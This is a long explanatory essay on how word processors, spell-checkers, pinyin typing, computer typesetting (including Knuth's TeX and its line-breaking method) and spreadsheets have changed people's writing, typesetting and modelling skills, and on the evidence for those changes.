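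Many students had paid typists for their clean copy. Halio (1990), in *Student Writing*, recalls that some also asked the typist to correct spelling and punctuation, so the finished essay partly reflected the typist's skill. Once students typed their own papers, they lost that second reader, though spell-checkers did some of this correcting. Early ones ran only after the writer had finished a draft, while later ones checked each word as the writer typed and underlined possible errors.

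Neat pages also stopped being a sign of careful work. Halio cites the researcher Colette Daiute's account of a student who had handed an adviser a badly written paper and explained, "I guess I didn't notice it because the printouts looked so good."

### Longer and somewhat better essays

Researchers tested word processors in schools much as they had tested calculators. *The Word Processor as an Instructional Tool* (Bangert-Drowns, 1993) pooled 32 studies in which two groups had identical writing lessons but only one used word processors. That group wrote better on average, although only about two-thirds of the 28 results for quality favoured the word processor. Bangert-Drowns found that weaker writers gained most. Students who used word processors also wrote more, but they didn't like writing any better.

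In *The Effect of Computers on Student Writing*, Goldberg, Russell and Cook pooled 26 K–12 studies from 1992 to 2002. Pupils who wrote on computers produced longer pieces (effect size 0.50) and better ones (0.41) than those who used pencil and paper. The gain in quality would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 66th percentile. Later meta-analyses by Steve Graham and colleagues found gains in quality of roughly half a standard deviation.

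Longer essays tend to get higher marks, so some of the gain in quality may just reflect the gain in length. Like the results of tests that allowed calculators, the effect sizes don't show how well the same pupils would do without a word processor. Russell (1999), in *Testing On Computers*, followed up earlier evidence that written tests on paper may underestimate pupils who are used to computers. A low mark on paper doesn't show whether such a pupil writes well but is slow with a pencil, or depends on being able to rearrange the text later.

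There is some evidence that people plan less when they write on a computer. In the late 1980s, Christina Haas asked experienced writers and students to think aloud while they wrote, sometimes with pen and paper and sometimes on a word processor. They planned less on the word processor, especially before they began writing, and thought less about the piece as a whole.

Planning saves the most work when changes are laborious. A writer who can move a paragraph in seconds can find the right order by trying several, so planning less isn't necessarily a loss. But this works only if the writer does reorganise the draft. Goldberg and colleagues found just six studies that measured revision well enough to include in their review, and the results of those studies were mixed.

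### Ninety years of mistakes in student essays

American researchers have been counting the mistakes in college students' essays since the First World War. For *Mistakes Are a Fact of Life*, Lunsford and Lunsford collected first-year essays from across the country and had volunteers mark the errors in 877 of them. They compared the results with three earlier studies, including one by Andrea Lunsford and Robert Connors of 3,000 essays from the mid-1980s. Almost all students still wrote by hand in the mid-1980s, but by 2006 almost all used word processors.

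| Study | Average length in words | Errors per 100 words |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1917 | 162 | 2.11 |
| 1930 | 231 | 2.24 |
| 1986 | 422 | 2.26 |
| 2006 | 1,038 | 2.45 |

The error rate barely changed, while the average essay became more than six times as long. At these rates, an average essay had about 10 errors in 1986 and 25 in 2006 because essays were longer, which may still have made teachers feel that standards were collapsing. Essays had been getting longer well before students had computers, so the word processor can't explain all of that growth.

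The last two rows of the table are not quite comparable, because the 1986 count left out spelling errors, which Connors and Lunsford had found so numerous that they studied them separately. Without spelling errors, the 2006 rate would be about 2.30 per 100 words, almost the same as twenty years earlier. Adding them to the 1986 count changes the comparison more. Lunsford and Lunsford report that spelling errors outnumbered the others by three to one. If this means three times as many as the next most common error, the 3,000 essays contained about 9,900 spelling errors, or 0.8 per 100 words. The full 1986 rate would then be about 3 errors per 100 words, and it would have fallen by nearly a fifth by 2006.

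Nearly all of that improvement was in spelling. The 2006 essays had about 0.16 spelling errors per 100 words, down roughly 80 per cent. Many of the remaining errors were proper names or words that sound like the intended word, such as "their" for "there", which a spell-checker usually can't catch.

Meanwhile, "wrong word" became the most common error, rising from about 0.18 per 100 words in 1986 to 0.34 in 2006. This increase is less certain than the fall in misspellings, because the coders in 2006 counted some wrong prepositions as wrong words, while the earlier study had a separate category for prepositions. If every preposition error from 1986 had been counted as a wrong word, the 1986 rate would have been 0.30, and most of the increase would disappear.

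Most of the essays from the 1980s were personal stories, but by 2006 teachers mainly set arguments and research papers. About 16 per cent of the errors in 2006 involved citing or quoting sources, which personal stories seldom require. The later sample also included students whose first language wasn't English, while the earlier one had left out the few essays that seemed to be by such students. Both changes would tend to raise the error rate, so it is mildly encouraging that the rate stayed level outside spelling.

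Error counts also depend on how closely people look. When one of the 2006 coders rechecked the essays for only a particular missing comma, she found more of them than the coders who were looking for forty kinds of error. A low error rate also doesn't make an essay interesting or its argument sound. But the counts are good evidence against the collapse in basic correctness that many critics had alleged. The essays contained almost no text-message abbreviations, although some critics had blamed text messaging.

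Easy editing did cause a few mistakes. Some of the broken sentences seemed to come from students pasting in part of another sentence, or deleting half of a phrase and leaving the rest. A student copying out a final draft by hand would have had to write every word of such a sentence and might have noticed the problem.

### How a spell-checker produces wrong words

A basic spell-checker looks up each word in a list. If the word isn't there, it underlines the word and suggests similar ones from the list. It doesn't check whether a listed word is the one the writer meant, so it accepts "form" typed in place of "from".

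A spell-checker's suggestions can make an error worse. A student who misspells "frantic" may accept "fanatic", an example that Lunsford and Lunsford found in student essays. Macmillan's *Spell checkers*, a page from a writing textbook, warns that a misspelt "probably" may become "portly". Most readers would have understood the original misspelling and thought a little less of the writer's spelling. The replacement changes the meaning of the sentence, and the spell-checker no longer underlines the word because it is spelt correctly.

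Nobody knows how many of the wrong words in the 2006 essays began this way. Others seemed to come from using a thesaurus without a dictionary, from confusing words that sound alike, or from careless proofreading.

Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues gave students a one-page business letter to correct in Microsoft Word, with the spelling and grammar checkers on for some and off for the rest. Without the software, students with higher verbal scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, left an average of 5 errors and those with lower scores left 12.3, according to *Beware the spelling checker*, a news report on the study's 33 undergraduates. With the software on, the higher scorers left an average of 16 errors and the lower scorers 17.

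The full experiment had 65 participants, about half of them graduate students. The letter contained five real errors that Word flagged, five real errors that it missed, and five correct passages that it flagged as wrong. One of the missed errors was "role-out" for "roll-out". In one of the correct passages, "Multiple regression was run", Word suggested "regressions". A user who accepted that would then see "was" underlined, change it to "were", and end up with a grammatical sentence that meant something different.

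The checker helped everyone with the errors that Word flagged correctly, and the weaker writers caught up with the stronger ones. But on the false alarms, both groups did much worse with the checker on because they changed text that had been right, and verbal skill did not measurably protect them from this.

The checker hurt the stronger writers more than the weaker ones when it came to errors that Word missed. The stronger writers found far more of these errors than the weaker group with the checker off, but with it on they left about twice as many uncorrected and did no better than the weaker group. They seem to have assumed that text without an underline was correct. In the calculator experiments, by contrast, students who knew more mathematics were more likely to spot a wrong answer.

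These results are good evidence of automation bias, but they exaggerate the harm a checker does in ordinary writing. The letter contained as many false alarms and missed errors as useful warnings. But if a draft has ten misspellings and one wrong word, a checker that helps the writer fix the misspellings but makes her overlook the wrong word still leaves a much cleaner draft. The students were also editing someone else's letter, and a writer who meant "frantic" is more likely to notice "fanatic" than a stranger is.

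The software was also poor by later standards. An analysis by Kies found that Word 2003 caught only six of the twenty most common grammar errors, and gave a wrong suggestion for two of those six. A better checker would mislead users less often, but they might then have even less reason to read the text themselves.

### Did the Macintosh make students write worse?

In January 1990 Marcia Halio, who helped run the writing programme at the University of Delaware, suggested in the magazine Academic Computing that Apple's Macintosh might be bad for students' prose. The Macintosh had icons, a mouse and a choice of typefaces, while IBM computers of the time required users to type commands. Delaware offered first-year writing classes on both machines. Halio thought the Macintosh students wrote childish, error-filled essays on trivial subjects such as fast food and dating, whereas the IBM students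 wrote about capital punishment and nuclear war.

Halio asked five instructors who had taught both kinds of class whether they had noticed a difference. All four who replied said they had. She then ran twenty randomly selected essays through a program that analyses style.

| Measure | Macintosh | IBM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complex sentences | 30% | 49.5% |
| Average sentence length | 16.3 words | 22.6 words |
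| Reading level (US school grade) | 7.95 | 12.1 |
| Misspellings per essay | 15 | 4 |

The first three of these four apparent signs of bad writing overlap. Complex sentences tend to be longer, and the reading level comes from the Kincaid formula, which adds 0.39 of a grade for each extra word in the average sentence. The 6.3-word difference in average sentence length therefore accounts for about 2.5 of the 4.15 grades between the groups, and longer words account for the rest. A higher reading level also means that a text is harder to read, which isn't necessarily better. Many editors would prefer the shorter sentences, though the misspellings are harder to excuse.

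Academics attacked the article on Humanist, an email discussion list. Charney (1990), in *machined writing, cont*, objected that the students had chosen their own classes. Weaker writers might have picked the Macintosh because it was easier to learn, and they might have written just as badly on an IBM. Halio had noted that everyone's test scores fell in the university's middle range, but Charney thought she should have compared the two groups' average scores.

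Seidenberg (1990), in *quality of writing, cont*, suspected that handsome printing had made ordinary prose look worse by contrast. He proposed letting students write on different machines but printing all their essays in the same format. His suspicion is a fair criticism of the teachers' impressions, because they knew which students had used which machine. It doesn't affect the style program's figures, because the program didn't analyze typefaces.

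Daniel Atkinson, a biochemist, pointed out that the Macintosh students had chosen sillier topics before they started typing. In Kessler and Atkinson's *Halio again* (1990), he concluded that frivolous students had chosen the machine they considered a toy. But students who ended up in a Macintosh class without choosing the machine could also have picked lighter topics because it seemed like a toy, which would be an effect of the machine.

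Halio's reply gives this possibility some support. In a letter in Heim and Hoyt (1990), *Halio again; Writing on Macs vs. PCs*, she reported that 75 per cent of students in a survey hadn't noticed they were signing up for a computer class and had chosen it for the time of day or some other reason. If only a quarter of the students chose deliberately, and the others were alike, that quarter would have to differ by 44 misspellings per essay to produce an average gap of 11. Deliberate choice therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

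However, the survey took place in the autumn of 1989, about a year after the sampled students had enrolled. Students in the same class also share a teacher, discuss the same examples and copy one another's ideas for topics, so twenty essays from a few classes contain much less information than twenty from unconnected students. Halio's figures were worth following up with a proper experiment, which she had begun by then, but they didn't justify warning schools about the Macintosh.

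Newspapers spread the story anyway. According to Pessimists Archive's *when the mac ruined writing*, the New York Times noted in 1992 that no study had yet refuted Halio. In 1995 the journal Computers and Composition published a study that tried to correct the flaws in her design and found no support for her claim. By then the question was becoming less important in practice, because other computers had also adopted icons and mice. The essays that Lunsford and Lunsford collected in 2006 had fewer than two spelling errors each, compared with fifteen in Halio's Macintosh sample, though spell-checkers probably account for most of the difference.

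### Forgetting how to write Chinese characters

Typing in Chinese usually doesn't require the writer to produce the character, whereas typing in English still requires producing most of a word's letters in order. With the most common Chinese method, the user types the pronunciation in Roman letters, known as *pinyin*, and picks the right character from a list. To write the character for "chess", for example, a person types "qi" and recognises 棋 among other characters with the same sound. Writing it by hand means recalling twelve strokes and where each one goes.

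Many Chinese speakers now know which character they want but can't write it by hand, a problem researchers call *character amnesia*. Language Log's *They're not learning how to write characters!* gives the usual explanation, that literate adults who always type no longer practise the strokes. Character amnesia is therefore one of the more plausible cases of a writing tool causing people to lose a skill.

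Character amnesia is a real problem. Xu, Langsford and colleagues (2026), in *A 30-item Test for Assessing Chinese Character Amnesia in Child Handwriters*, cite a survey of 2,517 people in which 98.8 per cent had experienced it and 29.5 per cent experienced it regularly. The first figure is not very informative because it includes anyone who has ever forgotten a single character. Dictation tests are more informative. In earlier studies, college students forgot about 5.6 per cent of the characters they had to write.

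Xu and colleagues used a similar test with 40 fifth-graders aged 10 and 11. Each child heard 800 characters in short phrases, such as "the *qi* in *xiaqi*" (to play chess), and wrote each character on paper. The child then saw the correct character and reported whether they had written it correctly, had known it but forgotten how to write it, or had not known which character to write. Helpers checked the handwriting against these reports, and the researchers dropped three children whose reports were unreliable.

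The remaining children forgot 4 per cent of the characters on average, and the worst forgot 13 per cent. Forgetting was concentrated in certain characters. Of the 800 characters, 360 were never forgotten, while about 42 per cent of the children who knew the character for "boot" couldn't write it. The test left out very simple characters, so the children would probably have got stuck less often when writing an ordinary letter.

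The children's list included only characters that the school curriculum had covered before fifth grade, so the two averages don't show that people forget more as they get older. Some of the children's failures may also reflect poor learning rather than forgetting, because a child who had learned a character badly would report the same thing as one who had once written it easily.

None of these figures shows how much typing contributed. People who wrote everything by hand presumably forgot some characters too, so measuring the effect of typing would require results from the same dictation before people had computers. Almog argues in *Reassessing the Evidence of Chinese "Character Amnesia"* (2019) that most of the evidence people cite is unreliable or doesn't measure what they think it does. According to Chesbro (2023), even the newer experiments had mostly focused on which characters people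 forget rather than on the people themselves. A comparison of heavy and light typists with similar schooling would be more useful.

Typing may also give people some practice with the shapes of characters, because they have to choose the right one from a list. *The Impact of Writing Modes on Chinese Character Cognitive Processing* reports an experiment in which both handwriting and pinyin typing helped people learning Chinese as a second language remember characters' forms. But these people were still learning the characters, so the result doesn't show that typing is enough to preserve an adult's handwriting.

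Reading is more likely to survive than handwriting, since typists recognise characters all day. People with character amnesia can, by definition, still recognise the characters they can't write, but the dictation tests didn't measure how quickly or how well anyone could read. In 2013 Li Hai Tan and colleagues reported that Chinese primary pupils who used pinyin typing more tended to read worse. The cause may have been the typing, or spending more time on computers and less on books. An experiment could separate the two by randomly assigning some pupils extra handwriting practice and testing everyone's reading a year later.

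## Typesetting: a fall in quality and a recovery through software

Until the 1980s, most text had to be set in type by a compositor before it became a book or newspaper, a craft that took years of apprenticeship to learn. Phototypesetting and then desktop publishing moved most of this work to typists, and later to writers and designers. At least some books looked worse partway through this change, then better again once programmers had built part of the craft into software.

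### What a compositor did

Printed text usually has a straight right-hand edge, which an ordinary typewriter can't produce. When a compositors' strike hit the American magazine Literary Digest in November 1919, the staff typed the articles and printed photographs of the typescript. The issue went to press on schedule, but the text had a ragged right-hand edge. According to Time, the Digest was offering $100,000 to anyone who could make typewritten text line up like print.

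A compositor straightened the edge of the text, or *justified* it, by changing the width of the gaps between words. Near the end of each line he had to judge whether the next word would fit, and if not, whether to break it with a hyphen. Where he put the hyphen mattered too, because a reader who sees "leg-" at the end of a line doesn't expect "legend".

Mathematics was harder because a formula runs up and down as well as across, and its spacing depends on its meaning. The minus sign in *a − b* needs space on both sides because it separates two quantities, but in *−b* it should sit close to the letter it belongs to. The National Bureau of Standards' 1967 review *Automatic Typographic-Quality Typesetting Techniques* lists ten of the compositor's functions, from choosing typefaces to laying out pages and setting equations.

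Machines had sped up this work since the late nineteenth century. The Linotype cast each line as a single piece of hot metal. The Monotype cast every character separately, following holes its operator had punched in a paper tape at a keyboard. Operators of both machines still decided on spacing and hyphens, so they needed much of the old skill.

### Phototypesetting

A phototypesetter shines light through a negative of each letter onto film or photographic paper, which workers then paste up into pages. In the early 1960s newspapers began using computers to justify the text. The computer adds up the widths of the letters and spaces in each line, compares the total with the column width, and adjusts the spaces to fit.

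*Computerized Publishing*, a mid-1960s report from the National Academies Press, counted about 200 computers that printers were using or had ordered. Typists worked faster and needed less training because they no longer decided spacing and hyphenation. The new phototypesetters set 1,000 to 2,000 lines a minute, compared with about 15 for the fastest hot-metal machines.

Computers were still poor at hyphenation. English is too irregular for a short set of rules to cover, and a full dictionary needed more memory than many machines had. Even a dictionary can't settle every case, since American printers divide "record" as "rec-ord" when it is a noun and "re-cord" when it is a verb.

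Phototypesetting raised or lowered quality depending on what it replaced, and some documents improved at once. The National Library of Medicine had printed its index of medical articles on a standard computer printer. Such printers typically produced capital letters with fixed spacing. In 1964 the library switched to a phototypesetter with capital and lowercase letters in three sizes.

### The compositors' jobs

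Wallace and Kalleberg (1982), in *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft*, analysed data on the American printing industry from 1931 to 1978 and found that skill levels had fallen, largely because firms had adopted more capital-intensive methods. They argue that falling profit margins after the Second World War led large printers to buy computerised typesetting. Compositors' own accounts are consistent with these findings.

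Cynthia Cockburn interviewed fifty skilled print craftsmen for *Brothers* (1983), according to Blackwell's. Extracts in Whiki's *Cockburn 1983* describe how compositors had to give up the Linotype's 90-key layout for a typewriter keyboard. One manufacturer offered the old layout on its new machines, but Cockburn found that most employers and manufacturers considered it "economically and politically important" to get rid of that layout. Compositors with decades of experience therefore became beginners on a keyboard that typists already knew how to use.

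Cockburn also doubted that compositors' status had ever rested on technical skill alone. By the end of the nineteenth century, about 750 women in Edinburgh were competing with male compositors. When the men campaigned to exclude them, 300 women signed a memorial pointing out that women had been running most of the city's Monotype machines and were "entirely competent". The employers still agreed to take on no new female learners until 1916. The work took skill, but its reputation as a man's craft depended partly on keeping women out.

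Hochwald found that computerised typesetting at New York's newspapers replaced skilled manual jobs with clerical "women's work" and professional or technical jobs. This resembles the hollowing out of manufacturing that Katz and Margo described.

Press operators fared better than compositors. Stein (2016), in *Masculinity and Material Culture in Technological Transitions*, interviewed former staff of the government printing office in Sydney, which began replacing its letterpress machines in the late 1970s. The new presses used light metal plates instead of heavy type, but each operator still ran a large machine and had to set it up carefully. Many retrained willingly and still thought of themselves as craftsmen. The compositors' trade disappeared in the second half of the 1980s, when desktop publishing removed the need for anyone to handle the author's text a second time.

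### Donald Knuth's proofs

Some of the clearest evidence that quality fell comes from Donald Knuth, a Stanford University computer scientist who could compare two editions of his own book. He had rewritten more than half of the second volume of *The Art of Computer Programming* for a new edition. The first edition had been set on Monotype machines, but the publisher used phototypesetting for the new one. Knuth told Web of Stories that the proofs "looked awful."

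In a 1986 talk, *Remarks to Celebrate the Publication of Computers & Typesetting*, Knuth complained of poor spacing, especially in the mathematics, and of typefaces that were terrible compared with the originals. This is one author's opinion of one book, and the National Bureau of Standards had noted that typographic quality depends more on taste and tradition than on measurement. Still, the publisher took the complaint seriously enough to offer to reset everything by Monotype, a method Knuth expected to die out before he finished the later volumes.

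Knuth then saw proofs of another book from a new digital machine, which built letters out of dots too fine for him to see. The trouble was therefore not inherent in computer typesetting. He realised that a computer scientist could work on the problem, since each page was now a pattern of ones and zeros. In May 1977 he began designing a typesetting program called TeX.

TeX contains rules for typesetting mathematics that a compositor would have learned in training. It sorts symbols into kinds, such as operators and relations, and spaces them accordingly. An author who types a formula gets a properly spaced minus sign without knowing there is a rule.

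According to Knuth, the formatting of text reached the quality he wanted after about two years, but he took seven years to produce letterforms he began to like. He expected to celebrate when the new Volume 2 arrived in January 1981, but he told Web of Stories that it was "one of the worst days of my life" because he didn't like what he saw. The letters were presumably what disappointed him, since by his account the formatting was already good.

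### Choosing the line breaks for a whole paragraph

The simplest way to break a paragraph into lines is to fit as many words as possible on each line before starting the next. This can leave a line with wide gaps when a long word doesn't fit at its end. A careful compositor might go back and move a word from an earlier line. Knuth and his student Michael Plass found a way for a computer to do this for every paragraph.

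Their method starts with how far each gap can comfortably stretch. A line's *stretch ratio*, r, is the extra width it needs divided by the total of these amounts for its gaps. Its *badness* is about 100r³. Doubling the ratio makes the badness eight times as large, so badness is close to zero for a slightly loose line and rises steeply as the line gets looser. The same formula applies to lines that have to shrink, but the program never shrinks the gaps beyond a fixed limit.

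Suppose each gap between words can widen by up to 1 unit. Filling the lines one at a time leaves the first line, which has eight gaps, 0.8 units short, and the second, which has ten, 10 units short. Each gap must then widen by 0.1 units in the first line and by 1 unit in the second. Moving a short word and its gap, 3.4 units in all, from the first line to the second makes the spacing even, with every gap widening by 0.6 units.

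| Method | First line | Second line | Total badness |
|---|---|---|---:|
| One line at a time | 0.8 ÷ 8 = 0.1, badness 0.1 | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0, badness 100 | 100.1 |
| Planning ahead | 4.2 ÷ 7 = 0.6, badness 21.6 | 6.6 ÷ 11 = 0.6, badness 21.6 | 43.2 |

The first line gets worse, but the total falls by more than half. In Knuth and Plass's full formula, the program adds 1 to each line's badness and squares the result before adding up the lines. The total is then about 10,202 without planning ahead and 1,022 with it, a tenfold difference. The program also adds penalties for faults such as hyphens at the ends of two lines in a row.

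A paragraph with 60 possible line breaks has more than a billion billion combinations of breaks, too many to try one by one. Instead, the program works through the text and keeps only the best ways to set the lines up to each possible break. If two ways end at the same break with similar spacing in their last lines, the rest of the paragraph can be set equally well after either, so the program can discard the worse one.

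The results still have flaws. *Towards More Homogeneous Paragraphs* (Verna, 2025) shows a thirteen-line paragraph that TeX set loosely at the top and tightly at the bottom. TeX sorts lines into four classes, from tight to very loose, and penalises adjacent lines only if they are more than one class apart. Here it penalised one pair of lines because one of them was just over a threshold, but did not penalise another pair whose spacing differed more. Verna used much narrower classes and made the penalty grow with the difference. The original method and two versions of the refinement produced the same line breaks in 64 per cent of 1,279 paragraphs from *Moby-Dick*, so the old rules were already good enough for most of them.

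### Desktop publishing

From the mid-1980s, an office could lay out its own pages with a personal computer, a laser printer and page-layout software. Professional designers were wary of amateurs doing this. History of Information (2012) reports that when the book designer Adrian Wilson read the claim that TeX would let authors influence the format of their books, he commented, "author as designer! no". It also judged that even in 2012 few writers without expert knowledge could produce an attractive book.

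But most people who made club newsletters had never worked with a compositor. They had used typewriters, so even a plain laser-printed page was an improvement. Good defaults gave them well-drawn letters and reasonable margins before they chose anything. Templates went further by storing a designer's decisions for others to reuse. In LaTeX, a system built on TeX, the author marks a line as a heading and the template sets its size and the space around it.

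The overall effect would be hard to measure, because an influx of amateurs can lower the average quality of typeset pages even if nobody's work gets worse.

Customers' files often caused trouble in printing firms. For *Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs in the Printing Industry*, Lewis (1997) interviewed 48 people, mostly at six firms that were moving to desktop systems. Many were *strippers*, who assembled films of text and pictures into pages on a light table. One complained that he now spent much of his time fixing work that had come off a computer. Another said the machine did the job "much nicer and better", but that people could learn to operate it without knowing the reason for each step.

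The new operators often didn't understand *trapping*, which means making neighbouring colours overlap slightly so that a small shift on the press doesn't leave a white gap. One supervisor found it easier to teach computing to a printer than printing to a computer user. Some strippers enjoyed the new work and found the old job monotonous by comparison, so not everyone experienced the change as a loss of skill.

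### Why part of the craft came back

Knuth could still learn from people who had the old knowledge. Hans Wolf of the publisher Addison-Wesley taught him how the Monotype systems had set his earlier books, and the type designers Hermann Zapf and Matthew Carter helped him with the letters. By contrast, the people reviving Dhaka muslin had to start without anyone who could spin the finest thread.

Spacing was also unusually easy to turn into rules. The National Bureau of Standards quotes a specialist named Duncan, who could think of no feature of style that everyone agreed on, except perhaps "close, even spacing". The Knuth–Plass method optimises almost exactly this. The shape of a good letter is harder to specify, which helps explain why Knuth's typefaces took much longer.

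Somebody also had to see the difference and care about it. Ordinary readers couldn't be relied on to do so, because they hardly notice good line breaks, according to a patent application at the European Patent Office. Knuth noticed because he loved books and had the earlier edition to compare. Commercial software was slow to follow. CreativePro's *The Importance of Paragraph Composition* (2007) reports that Adobe's InDesign could choose breaks across a whole paragraph, but QuarkXPress and Microsoft Word still couldn't. Some InDesign users switched the feature off because they didn't like earlier lines moving when they edited a later one.

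Software has not replaced all of the compositor's judgement. The notes to *Text KnuthPlass*, a program that uses the method, call the method "pretty much the gold standard" but list faults it doesn't prevent. These include "rivers", where gaps line up into white streaks down the page, and consecutive lines that begin or end with the same word. The method also handles one paragraph at a time, so it can't improve a page by changing several paragraphs together. A person can still fix these faults by hand, but most documents are no longer seen by anyone trained to look for them.

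The firms Lewis visited in 1995 still had people with that training. One manager paired experienced printers with younger computer operators so that the operators would pick up some of the traditional knowledge. At another firm, colleagues kept asking a retrained stripper questions about printing.

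## Spreadsheets: modelling by people not trained to check models

Spreadsheets spread through offices at about the same time as desktop publishing, and they too let people do work they had not been trained to do. Anyone trained in typesetting can see a badly spaced line, but a wrong formula in a spreadsheet is much harder to spot because the screen normally shows only the number it produces.

Before personal computers had spreadsheets, a manager who wanted a five-year forecast could ask a programmer to write one for the company's computer or have clerks work it out on paper. On paper, changing the price assumed for the first year meant recalculating every figure that depended on it. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. The user typed numbers and formulas into the cells of a grid, and the program updated the results almost at once whenever a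 number changed.

Spreadsheets greatly lowered the skill needed to build a *model*, a set of linked calculations that represents something like a firm's finances, but did much less to help people tell whether a model was right. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, note that control of software development passed from professionals to millions of spreadsheet users, few of whom had any formal training for it. Senior people soon relied on the results. In a 1996 survey of 256 people who each described a spreadsheet they had built, 42 per cent named their chief executive as the most senior person to use its data.

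### Why a wrong formula is hard to see

Suppose a shop lists its prices in column B, starting at B2, and puts the tax rate in cell D1. The formula =B2*D1 gives the tax on the first item. When the user copies it to the next row, the program moves both references down and produces =B3*D2. If D2 is empty, the tax comes out as zero, which is easy to notice, but if it contains last year's tax rate, the answer looks plausible.

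The user should have typed $D$1, which keeps the reference fixed. Powell and colleagues cite an experiment in which 82 per cent of computer-literacy students made mistakes with fixed references.

A correct formula can also be lost later, when someone types a number over it without realising that the cell contains a formula. The number may be correct that day, but it won't update when the figures behind it change. A survey of an Australian mining company found this mistake in about 30 per cent of its spreadsheets. Locking the formula cells prevents it, but surveys found that no more than half of spreadsheets used locking.

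Testing a formula with a few ordinary numbers may not reveal a mistake. Poon, Lau and colleagues give the example in *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (2023) of a company that pays 5 per cent commission on sales of $1,500 or more and 3 per cent on anything less. If the formula tests for "more than 1,500" instead, it is wrong only for someone who sells exactly $1,500, who receives $45 instead of $75.

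### Audits and laboratory studies

In a field audit, researchers or accountants examine spreadsheets that organisations actually use. They don't know how many errors these contain, so they can't tell how many they have missed. In a laboratory study, people build a spreadsheet from a written problem with a known answer. The researchers can then find every error, but the spreadsheets are small and the builders are usually students.

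Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected field audits and laboratory studies of spreadsheet errors for decades. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reported that field audits had found errors in 24 per cent of 367 spreadsheets. Nearly three-quarters of those spreadsheets came from a British tax audit that counted only errors large enough to require extra tax. In the audits from 1997 onwards, which generally used better methods, 91 per cent of 54 spreadsheets contained errors. In the laboratory studies, about a thousand people built 1,170 spreadsheets, and 51 per cent of these had at least one error, even though most contained only 25 to 50 cells.

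One of the laboratory tasks was to price a bid to build a wall, which required no special knowledge. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko reports that 38 per cent of 72 students' models were wrong, although only 1.7 per cent of the cells were. In another study using the wall task, about half the errors were omissions, such as forgetting to include the number of people in a crew or the number of hours in a working day. Omissions are especially hard to find because there is no wrong cell to look at.

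Experience seemed to help little. On the wall task, 35 per cent of undergraduates and 35 per cent of business students with little experience of building spreadsheets made an error, compared with 24 per cent of business students with at least 250 hours of experience. Panko found no significant difference between the groups, but the most experienced group had only 17 people, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

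In the most detailed field audit, reported in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) found errors in 47 of 50 spreadsheets from companies, public bodies and the web. The errors affected 1.79 per cent of the 270,722 formula cells. Each mistake affected ten cells on average, because users had copied the faulty formulas.

| Type of error | Separate mistakes | Cells affected |
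|---|---:|---:|
| Number typed into a formula | 182 | 2,111 |
| Reference to the wrong cell | 159 | 1,074 |
| Wrong logic | 106 | 1,389 |
| Copying and pasting | 17 | 206 |
| Something left out | 13 | 65 |
| Wrong input data | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 483 | 4,855 |

Many formulas in the largest group gave the right answer at the time. For example, multiplying a price by 1.2 to add a 20 per cent tax is correct until the tax rate changes. Without this group, the share of wrong cells falls to about 1.0 per cent.

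But the auditors probably missed some errors. They were students and recent graduates with about ten hours' training, spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, and couldn't question the people who had built it. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) suggests that they may have overlooked the kinds of mistake that auditing software can't find. The table partly supports this criticism. Omissions, which an outsider is unlikely to notice without access to the builder, made up less than 3 per cent of the mistakes, compared with 31 and 53 per cent in two of Panko's laboratory studies.

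### Where the 94 per cent comes from

In August 2024 a press notice, *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024), presented the 94 per cent figure as a new finding by Poon and colleagues. But their paper reviewed research published since 1987, and they audited no spreadsheets for it. They gave the figure in their introduction, citing two earlier articles for it, one of them by Panko.

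The figure very probably goes back to a table in which Panko averaged seven sets of field audits from 1995 to 2004. Powell and colleagues criticised that table in their 2008 review, sixteen years before the press notice. The table covered 88 spreadsheets, about 83 of which had errors. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most of the seven gave little detail about what the auditors counted as an error or how they looked for one.

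The largest source covered 30 financial models audited by the consulting firm Mercer. The auditors raised "issues" about 6.9 per cent of the distinct formulas, and Panko treated this as an error rate in the table. An issue isn't necessarily an error, though, and the auditors reviewed early versions, which the builders revised an average of six times before finishing.

Leaving out the Mercer models lowers the share of spreadsheets with errors only from 94 to 91 per cent, but it lowers the average share of wrong cells from the 5.2 per cent in Panko's table to about 1.3 per cent. The criticism therefore weakens the claim about how many errors these spreadsheets contained much more than the claim that most of them contained an error.

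It is still risky to apply the 94 per cent to all business spreadsheets, because few firms would pay an accountant to audit a trivial one. The actuary Louise Pryor points out that the choice of spreadsheets could bias the result either way, since auditors may see the most important ones, which people built with special care, or the ones that somebody already suspected of having errors.

Powell and colleagues' own audit also came to 94 per cent (47 of 50 spreadsheets), but its count included the typed-in numbers, so it doesn't confirm Panko's figure. They concluded that nobody could say accurately how common errors were, although no study of actual spreadsheets had found them to be rare.

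### How small error rates add up

Even a careful builder is likely to make a mistake somewhere in a large spreadsheet. If each formula has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a spreadsheet with 150 formulas has a 78 per cent chance of containing at least one error, because the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. With 350 formulas, the chance of an error rises to 97 per cent, as Pryor calculates in The Register's *Buggy spreadsheets* (2006). To reduce the risk for 150 formulas to 5 per cent, the builder would need an error rate of about one formula in 2,900.

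These figures should include each distinct formula only once, because copies of a formula usually share its mistakes. The typical spreadsheet in Powell and colleagues' audit had 1,294 formula cells but only 105 or 193 distinct formulas, depending on the program used to count them, so a spreadsheet with 150 distinct formulas is ordinary.

The 78 per cent figure also assumes that errors are independent. It is probably too high for a group of spreadsheets whose average error rate is 1 per cent, because error rates vary a lot between real spreadsheets. In three large workbooks at one industrial firm, the share of wrong cells was 0.08, 1.3 and 6.7 per cent. If half of all builders never made a mistake and the other half got 2 per cent of their formulas wrong, the average would still be 1 per cent, but only about 48 per cent of spreadsheets with 150 formulas would contain an error.

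### Errors that change a decision

A company might plan to build a warehouse if it expects a return above 8 per cent. If its spreadsheet shows 12 per cent when the right answer is 11, the error doesn't change the decision. If the spreadsheet shows 8.5 per cent when the right answer is 7.5, an error of the same size leads to a bad investment.

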